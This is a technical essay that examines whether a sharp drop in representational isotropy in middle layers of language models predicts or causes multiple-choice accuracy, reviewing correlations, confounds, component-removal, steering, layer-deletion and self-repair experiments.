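| Layout | Examples | Accuracy | Change in log IsoScore | Accuracy rank | Change rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | 83.6% | −0.58 | 3.5 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Block | 2 | 85.5% | −0.55 | 10 | 2.5 | 56.25 |
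| Block | 4 | 86.3% | −0.51 | 12 | 6.5 | 30.25 |
| Compact | 0 | 83.8% | −0.55 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Compact | 2 | 85.0% | −0.52 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Compact | 4 | 85.8% | −0.51 | 11 | 6.5 | 20.25 |
| Delimited | 0 | 80.1% | −0.53 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Delimited | 2 | 83.6% | −0.44 | 3.5 | 9 | 30.25 |
| Delimited | 4 | 85.3% | −0.46 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Inline | 0 | 81.6% | −0.34 | 2 | 12 | 100 |
| Inline | 2 | 84.5% | −0.43 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
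| Inline | 4 | 85.2% | −0.40 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 288.5, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 288.5}{12 \times 143} \approx -0.01$$

The inline prompts without examples have the smallest drop and the second-lowest accuracy, which fits the expected pattern. The delimited prompts without examples do not fit it, because they have the lowest accuracy but a larger drop than eight of the other conditions.

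### How much the within-exam figures can show

A correlation near zero is weak evidence that two quantities are unrelated when one of them barely varies. On ARC-Easy, 11 of Qwen3-8B's 12 accuracies lie between 93.4% and 94.0%. With 5,100 questions, each has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so much of their order could be due to chance. On OpenBookQA, the accuracies span 6.2 points and the standard error is about 0.5, so the lack of correlation there is harder to attribute to chance.

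Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on OpenBookQA varies much more, from 37.1% to 67.3%, and the correlation is −0.8. The compact layout gives large drops and mostly high accuracy, while the inline layout without examples gives no drop and the lowest accuracy. The association in this model is unlikely to result from ranking tiny differences in accuracy.

However, the 12 points are not independent, because they come from the same questions, and prompts with two and four examples in the same layout usually give similar results. In effect, the correlation within an exam compares four layouts, each measured a few times.

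The comparison between exams has the same weakness. If the 48 points differ mainly by exam, they amount to only four observations, and four exams would fall into the expected order by chance one time in 24. A significance test that treated the points as independent would make a correlation of −0.90 look almost impossible to get by chance. The pattern is similar in all five models, but these are not five independent tests because every model took the same exams.

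With the model, exam and layout held fixed, increasing the number of examples from two to four raised accuracy on OpenBookQA in 19 of 20 comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The drop shrank in 15 of those 19, although it should usually have grown if its size tracked accuracy. Across the three exams other than MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose and the drop changed in 42 comparisons, and the drop shrank in 28 of them. Most of these changes are small, so they do not establish that a smaller drop means higher accuracy, but they count against using the drop to detect modest improvements in a model.

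The size of the drop also doesn't reliably show which model is more accurate. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B has more than twice the drop of Mistral-7B (−0.40 compared with −0.17) but a lower average accuracy (75.8% compared with 83.9%).

### A late transition could look like a small one

The fixed pair of layers could also affect the correlation. Coskun and colleagues chose the pair from averaged profiles. Conditions with large drops influence those averages most, and these conditions are mostly on the easier exams. The chosen layers may therefore suit easy questions better than hard ones.

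If the transition comes later on hard questions, as the hard decision layer did in Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation would partly reflect the transition's position rather than its size.

### Difficulty and confidence could drive both

Even a perfectly measured correlation would not show that a larger drop makes a model more accurate. Hard questions lower accuracy, and they could also keep the answer groups closer together. If difficulty had a correlation of −0.95 with accuracy and 0.95 with the change in log isotropy, accuracy and the change in log isotropy would correlate at about −0.90 without any direct link between them.

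The number of options could have a similar effect. MMLU-Pro has seven, which makes guessing less successful and should also make the drop smaller.

The model's confidence could also explain the link, because an unsure model should show a smaller drop and is usually less accurate. But the groups are based on the letter the model outputs, whether or not it is correct. If confidence explains the link, questions based on common misconceptions, which a model confidently gets wrong, should therefore produce a large drop and low accuracy. If they produced a small drop, confidence would be a poor explanation.

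Research on predicting errors suggests that question difficulty matters a great deal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sorted questions into three categories, which the model answered correctly 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% of the time. Adding information from the model's internal vectors improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best baseline, which was within the variation between test runs. According to the paper, a model need not represent correctness internally, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the output.

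Difficulty may not explain everything. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) included question difficulty in its baseline and found that vectors from early in the model's reasoning added little when comparing different questions. The vectors still helped distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is identical.

### When the link weakens or disappears

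Joshi and colleagues compared models rather than conditions. They measured the intrinsic dimension of the MLP output in each model's last layer and correlated it with accuracy on a given set of questions. Among six Llama models, lower dimension went with higher accuracy on every set for which they reported a correlation, but the correlation ranged from −0.14 on social science questions to −0.94 on film-review sentiment.

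They then included all the models that scored better than guessing and concluded that the correlation disappeared, but their figures are more mixed. The correlation stayed between −0.66 and −0.80 on two sets of film reviews and one of causal reasoning, but was between −0.29 and 0.05 on the other six, including all four from MMLU.

Instruction tuning can lower the dimension with or without a large change in accuracy. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the tuned version of Llama-3-8B had a dimension of 9.4, compared with 18.6 for the base model, and its accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 58.6%. On science questions from MMLU, the tuned version also had a lower dimension, 12.7 compared with 14.8, but the two versions' accuracies were almost the same, at 50.4% and 50.1%.

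This finding does not directly contradict the isotropy result, because Joshi and colleagues measured the level of a different quantity in the last layer, while Coskun and colleagues measured a change near the middle of the model or later. But the finding shows that a correlation between geometry and accuracy can depend heavily on which models and questions a study includes.

A more direct challenge comes from Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, because they kept the task and the model fixed. They asked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to classify sentences by emotion, such as joy or fear, and varied the worked examples in the prompt. They measured how well the last-token vectors separated the five emotions using manifold capacity:

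$$\alpha = \frac{P}{D^*}$$

Here $P$ is the number of categories and $D^*$ is roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear classifier can still separate one category from the rest after a random projection. With five categories, the capacity is 0.5 if separation takes ten dimensions and 1 if it takes five.

With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on which examples the prompt contained. Yet the best and worst runs had nearly identical capacity at every layer. Even the worst runs had higher capacity than a prompt with written instructions and no examples, although the instructions generally gave better accuracy than five or fewer examples.

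Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the difference to the readout, the step in which the output matrix turns the final vector into token scores. The categories can be well separated in directions that the matrix does not convert into the right words. Swapping the category names in the examples, so that joyful sentences were labelled "Anger", had a similar effect. Capacity stayed close to its value with the correct labels, but accuracy was low.

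Their scoring method may make the contrast with the isotropy study look sharper than it is. They counted an answer as wrong if the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was not the right label, whereas Coskun and colleagues considered only the permitted letters. Guessing among five emotions would give 20% accuracy, so in a run below 10% the model must often have produced other tokens or systematically confused the labels. Restricting the choice to the five labels might have narrowed the range of accuracy considerably.

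Capacity measures whether a classifier could separate the categories, while isotropy depends on how much of the variance the separation accounts for. Categories can remain perfectly separable while moving closer together, which would reduce the isotropy drop. Measuring isotropy in the best and worst runs would show whether it differs between them even though capacity does not.

### A more persuasive test of prediction

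A useful predictor should work on individual questions from an exam that researchers did not use to develop it, and it should add something to the confidence already visible in the output. Isotropy does not exist for a single question, but the separation score proposed earlier for locating the transition does. Let $J_i$ be the rise in this score for question $i$ across the transition, and let $c_i$ be the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's two most likely letters. The test would compare two predictions of whether the answer is correct:

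$$\operatorname{logit} p_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \operatorname{logit} p_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_i + \beta_2 J_i$$

Researchers would choose the layers and fit the coefficients on some exams, then test both predictions on the others. They could add each question's difficulty to both equations, measured as the share of other models that answer correctly. Four exams would be too few because a chance difference between them could still determine the result.

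Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran much of this kind of test on whole internal vectors. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 1,750 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. Their baseline combined the scores of the four letters, the agreement between repeated answers, and the text of the question and the chosen option. They then added the vector at the answer letter, from a layer about 70% of the way through the model.

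The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Model and baseline | Vector alone | Baseline | Baseline with vector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
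| Llama-3.1-8B, with its full response in the baseline | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The vector predicts errors well by itself, but much of the information it provides is already in the output. The gain from adding the vector to a baseline depends on how good the baseline is. In Llama, including the full response in the baseline reduced the gain by about a third. The held-out questions came from the same collection, so these tests do not show whether the gain would carry over to a new exam.

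Confidence can miss errors that another signal could catch. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, but whose mistakes all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help find the mistakes, because it is the same for every answer. In one test, they changed how problems were presented, for example by reordering the facts or adding irrelevant context, and predicted whether the model's answer was correct. For Qwen2.5-3B, using internal vectors as well as the model's confidence reduced the average squared error of these predictions from 0.243 to 0.231. For Llama-3.2-3B, the error stayed at about 0.244.

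The rise $J_i$ is a single number taken from vectors like these, so it would probably add less than the whole vector does. If $J_i$ did not improve on confidence, it would be a poor practical predictor, but it could still have a causal role. For example, if the separation of the answers makes the model confident, then $c_i$ already includes its effect, and adding $J_i$ would contribute nothing.

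## What happens when the transition is prevented?

Removing the strongest directions of variance just after the transition lowers accuracy by 15 to 38 percentage points in four of the five models. Later layers evidently depend on the information in those directions. That information is probably the answer itself, so the experiment does not show that falling isotropy helps a model to answer.

### Removing the ten strongest directions

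Coskun and colleagues used all-but-the-top, a method that Mu and colleagues (2018) devised to make word vectors more isotropic. They ran each model on 4,000 OpenBookQA questions in the block layout and found the ten principal components with the most variance at a given layer. They then ran the model on about 1,000 other questions, removed those components at the same layer and let the remaining layers continue. In its simplest form, the removal is

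$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{10} (u_i^\top h)\, u_i$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$ are the ten directions. Every question then has the same value, zero, along each of them, so they no longer distinguish one question from another.

They repeated this separately at four layers, from L−2 to L+1. At L+1, the removal prevents the isotropy cliff because it takes out the directions where the variance has just concentrated. The middle columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

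| Model | Normal accuracy | L−2 | L−1 | L | L+1 | Accuracy after removal at L+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.9% | −0.7 | −0.3 | −1.6 | −37.9 | 41.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | −4.8 | −4.9 | −7.1 | −34.0 | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | −1.4 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −26.3 | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | −1.1 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −14.8 | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −3.1 | 82.4% |

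Only Mistral-7B loses more than about 2 points before the transition. Its prompts had already begun to cluster by answer two layers earlier, so removing components there probably took away part of the answer too.

At L+1 the clusters disappear in all five models. The ARI between clusters and the model's own answers falls to 0.013 or less, and early decoding gets only 26% to 30% of answers right, about what a model would score by always giving the same letter. Final accuracy is higher in every model, so either some of the answer survives in weaker directions or later layers reintroduce it.

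Coskun and colleagues also strengthened the ten components. At L+1 this lowered the average IsoScore further in every model but changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

### Lost isotropy or a lost answer?

After the transition, the ten components hold between 43% and 73% of the variance. They almost certainly include the directions that separate the answers, since differences between answer groups make up roughly 40% of the variance in Qwen3-8B. Removing the components therefore both raises isotropy and erases the answer, and either effect could lower accuracy.

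The accuracy losses do not match the changes in isotropy very well. Removal at L+1 raised the average IsoScore by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 in every model, but Qwen2.5-3B lost twelve times as much accuracy as Qwen3-8B. Models with larger IsoScore increases did tend to lose more accuracy, but the increases are too similar to easily explain such different losses.

The amount of variance removed does not explain the losses either. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top ten components held 57% of the variance at layer L, and removing them lowered performance by 1.6 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, they held 43% at layer L+1, and removing them lowered performance by 26.3 points. The losses seem to depend more on what the components encode than on how much variance they hold.

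Setting a value to zero can also push a model towards one particular answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put interventions of this kind on a common scale. Suppose a component has the value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and let $m$ be the midpoint between them. Setting the component to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

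A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, a dose of 0 makes it favour neither answer, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the opposite prompt. Suppose a component has a value of 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. Setting that value to 0 gives a dose of −2 for true statements and 2 for false ones, so both now look more false than an ordinary false statement.

Something similar may have happened at L+1, since Llama-3.2-3B seems to have given one letter most of the time after the removal. The removal could have pushed the model's answers towards that letter on every question, or the model may default to one letter when it has no answer, as early decoding suggests it does just before the transition. Replacing each component with its average value over all questions would be closer to neutral than setting it to zero.

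Another limitation is that Coskun and colleagues tested no layer after L+1, yet they conclude that the disruption occurs only there. The residual stream carries the answer forward, so the same directions probably also hold it at L+2 and L+3. Removing them there could do even more harm, because fewer layers would remain to repair the damage. The experiment may have found the first layer where the answer is present and can be erased. The result would single out the transition only if the harm peaked at L+1 and then declined.

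The intervention experiments also used only one layout, apparently without worked examples, so they do not test whether the transition has the same role in different prompts. Testing the inline layout without examples would be especially informative, because four of the models show little or no drop in isotropy there. If removing the ten components at L+1 did no harm with that layout, the answer would have to reach the output by another route or at another layer.

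### The case for a causal role

Fragility alone does not explain the result, because removing the same number of directions one layer earlier did little harm, even when those directions held more than half the variance. All five models lost the most accuracy at L+1. Coskun and colleagues had chosen that layer for its geometry, not its effect on accuracy, so the geometric measures evidently identified a layer where intervention matters.

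Isotropy and information may also be harder to separate than the objection requires. Each layer normalises its input vector, so an answer that makes up only a small part of the vector remains a small part after normalisation, and unrelated variation could obscure it. The model may have to amplify the answer for later layers to use it, which would lower isotropy. The concentration of variance would then contribute to performance, even though it carries no information beyond the answer.

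This is the most plausible version of the causal claim. Testing it requires weakening the answer without erasing it.

### Changing isotropy and the answer separately

In the earlier example with 100 directions of variance 1, separating four answers added 50 to the variance in three of them and lowered the participation ratio to 7.9. If an experimenter then shrinks the distances between the groups to a quarter, the added variance falls to 3.125 and

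$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(97 + 3 \times 4.125)^2}{97 + 3 \times 4.125^2} \approx 81$$

This undoes most of the fall in isotropy. But the centres of the groups are still five standard deviations apart, so a linear classifier could identify about 98% of the answers. If a real model's accuracy collapsed after a change like this, its accuracy would depend on the strength of the answer signal and not just its presence. If accuracy held up, low isotropy would not be necessary for the model to answer correctly.

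The opposite test keeps isotropy low but scrambles the answers by replacing each question's ten component values with those of another question, chosen at random. The variances stay the same and the four clusters remain, but most questions are now in the wrong cluster. Patching studies of multiple-choice answers suggest that the model would usually output the other question's letter, which would show that low isotropy is not enough for a correct answer.

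| Change at L+1 | Isotropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ten strongest components | Rises | Largely erased |
| Shrink the distances between answer groups | Rises | Still readable |
| Exchange component values between questions | Stays the same | Replaced by another question's |
| Remove equally strong directions unrelated to the answer | May rise or fall | Intact |

The last row is a control for general damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, show why it is needed. They removed grammatical information from BERT's vectors and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Removing 585 directions that encoded detailed parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing 585 random directions cut it to 56.5%, so nearly half of the first drop would have occurred whatever the directions encoded.

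They also found that a classifier could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but the model did not seem to use this information. Erasing it only changed word prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%.

Removing ten random directions would be too weak a control for the isotropy cliff, because in a residual stream 4,096 wide they would hold only about 0.24% of the variance on average. A fairer control would be to subtract each answer group's average from its vectors, find the directions in which the remaining vectors vary most, and remove enough of them to match the variance of the answer directions. This would have to leave the answer directions untouched.

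Elazar and colleagues ran another control in which they gave the erased property back to the model and retrained its final step. With parts of speech restored, accuracy returned to 92.7%. The same control would prove little in multiple choice, because the restored property would be the letter that the model has to output. Restoring only the three directions that separate the answers, without retraining, would be more useful. If accuracy recovered, the other seven directions could not have caused much of the loss.

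More precise removal methods would also help. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares Elazar and colleagues' method with two newer ones. With the original method, removing random directions did more harm than removing the target property in two of three cases. This never happened with the newer methods, and giving the property back also restored performance better. With four letters, a precise method would need to remove at most three directions, whereas Coskun and colleagues removed ten.

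### Steering the answer

Moving a vector from one answer group to another changes the answer without erasing it. Haim and McNamee (2026) did this in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, using 144 calendar arithmetic prompts, such as working out which month is four months after March. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have an isotropy cliff, and Qwen2.5-7B.

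They steered the models in two ways at each layer. To change the input, they took the average vector for one starting month, subtracted it from the average for another, and added the difference at the token that named the month. To change the output, they grouped the prompts by the month $\gamma$ that the model predicted and added a similar difference at the last token:

$$V_\ell(\gamma, \gamma') = \bar h_\ell(\gamma') - \bar h_\ell(\gamma)$$

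where $\bar h_\ell(\gamma)$ is the average last-token vector at layer $\ell$ for prompts with prediction $\gamma$. They then measured how far the model's preference moved from the old month to the new one.

In all three models, steering the input had a larger effect than steering the last token in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and a smaller effect after that. Changing the number of months instead of the starting month gave the same pattern in the early layers. By the last third, the models depend mainly on information that has already reached the last token and much less on the original words.

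This agrees with the patching studies of multiple-choice answers, even though the model here has no option letters to choose from. The switch comes somewhat later than the isotropy cliff, which is a little past mid-depth in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. This may be because calendar arithmetic takes more layers than picking an option. The two methods also mark different points, because the answer could begin to reach the last token several layers before steering there becomes more effective than steering the input.

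Haim and McNamee also changed the direction and length of the last-token vector separately. In the last third of the layers, changing only the direction was enough to shift the preferred month, whereas changing only the length had no effect at any layer. This is good causal evidence that the direction carries the answer. But we can infer little about isotropy from it, because a vector can move from one group to another without changing how unevenly the vectors are distributed overall.

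They measured isotropy on ordinary text by computing the participation ratio for the full stop at the end of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, after scaling all the vectors to the same length. The ratio rose and fell in the early layers and then stabilised. They reported no sharp fall where the effective target of steering switched. Almost any word can follow a full stop, so there is no reason to expect the vectors to form a few large groups. This fits the view that the isotropy cliff appears when a model has to choose among a few outputs.

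### Deleting a whole layer

If no other layer could do what the transition layer does, deleting it should be disastrous. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, and swapping the last two layers was nearly as bad in some models, but the middle layers were robust. Swapping did less harm than deletion, so some neighbouring layers can apparently work in either order.

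A later revision added results on ARC-Easy and two more models with isotropy cliffs, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. The benchmark results followed the same general pattern. They count against the idea that one middle layer is indispensable for answering questions, but they do not test the cliff directly. Evaluations of ARC-Easy often score the text of each option instead of its letter, which does not require the model to retrieve a letter.

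Deleting layer L+1 is also a milder intervention than removing components from its output. Deletion stops the layer from adding the answer to the last token but leaves everything earlier layers wrote, so later layers can still fetch the answer from the options. A simple experiment would be to delete layer L+1 while the model answers the original prompts and see whether the isotropy cliff moves to the next layer.

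Lad and colleagues suggest that models process text in four stages: combining nearby tokens into words and names, building up features, turning those features into predictions from around mid-depth, and finally suppressing unlikely outputs. They caution that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages. The isotropy cliff could fall near the start of the prediction stage without being a boundary that every prompt shares.

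Neighbouring layers also respond to each other in ordinary use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, the two additions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both additions are equally long, the next layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous one added.

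This pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, where most of the isotropy cliffs occur. In Llama-3.1-8B, colons were among the tokens with the most such corrections, and three of the four layouts in the isotropy study end in a colon, so the last-token vector at L+1 may contain material that layer L+2 then removes. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer's correction grows roughly in proportion to what the previous layer adds, so altering one layer changes what the next one does.

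### Recovery after damage

Qwen3-8B has the clearest isotropy cliff of the five models, but preventing the cliff harms it least. After the components are removed at layer 24, its answers stay unreadable for several layers. The clusters return around layer 28, and early decoding recovers to about 80%, close to its usual level. The model can therefore answer correctly without clusters at layer 24, though it may still need them somewhere before the output. Researchers could test this by removing the components again at every later layer.

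Having more layers left to repair the damage does not explain the difference between models. Llama-3.1-8B has 15 layers from the transition to its output and Qwen3-8B has 12, yet Llama-3.1-8B loses 26.3 points.

Recovery after an internal intervention is known as self-repair. It makes accuracy a poor guide to what the damaged part normally contributes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the damage and the repair separately on sentences in which the model must choose between two names. They disabled attention heads that retrieve the right name and calculated

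$$\text{repair} = D - H$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution that the heads had made to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and $H$ is how much that lead actually shrank at the output.

When the direct loss was 0.5 logits (the units of a model's raw scores) in each model, the rest of the network in Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, so the final lead was slightly larger than before. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the loss remained. Someone looking only at the output would conclude that the heads were useless in the small model and important in the large one, although they had contributed equally to both.

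Repair was generally weaker in larger Pythia models, and the OPT family showed the same trend. In the isotropy study, by contrast, Qwen3-8B recovers much better than the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. But those models belong to different generations, and the study also used a different intervention.

Self-repair need not involve a backup that switches on after damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are already active in the undamaged model, where many of them work against the main signal. They found that a part's contribution to the output was close to a straight line:

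$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose defined earlier, $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the part responds to the main signal, and $\mathrm{own}_r$ is its contribution when that signal is neutral. If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0.1 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the part normally contributes −0.4. Neutralising the main signal changes this to 0.1. The contribution rises only because the part has stopped opposing the main signal, although it seems to be compensating for the loss of that signal.

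In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 directions tested responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it. This was a single task with two possible answers, so the pattern may not hold for multiple choice. It also cannot fully explain what happens in Qwen3-8B. If the answer is no longer present at the last token, weaker opposition to it will not supply the correct letter, so the model needs another source for it.

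The options themselves are the most likely source. If Coskun and colleagues altered only the last token, as their method suggests, the model's evaluations of the options were still intact at earlier tokens, and attention heads after layer 24 could have retrieved them again.

Work on corrupted prompts shows a similar movement of information. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted words in questions and then replaced some of the resulting vectors with vectors from the clean question. In the early layers, replacing vectors at the corrupted words had the most effect. In later layers, the largest effect shifted to other words and finally to the last token. Recovering from a corrupted input differs from recovering from an internal intervention, but in both cases the model may be able to draw on several earlier tokens.

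Qwen3-8B's recovery suggests that layers 25 to 28 can bring in the answer when layer 24's result is missing. If so, the mechanism is not layer 24 itself but the last token collecting the chosen answer from the options, which usually happens at layer 24 but can happen later. Researchers could test this by repeating the removal while preventing the last token from attending to the options in all later layers. If Qwen3-8B no longer recovered, the earlier recovery must have involved collecting the answer from the options again. If it still recovered, enough of the answer had probably survived in the weaker directions, or the model had stored a copy at a token after the options.
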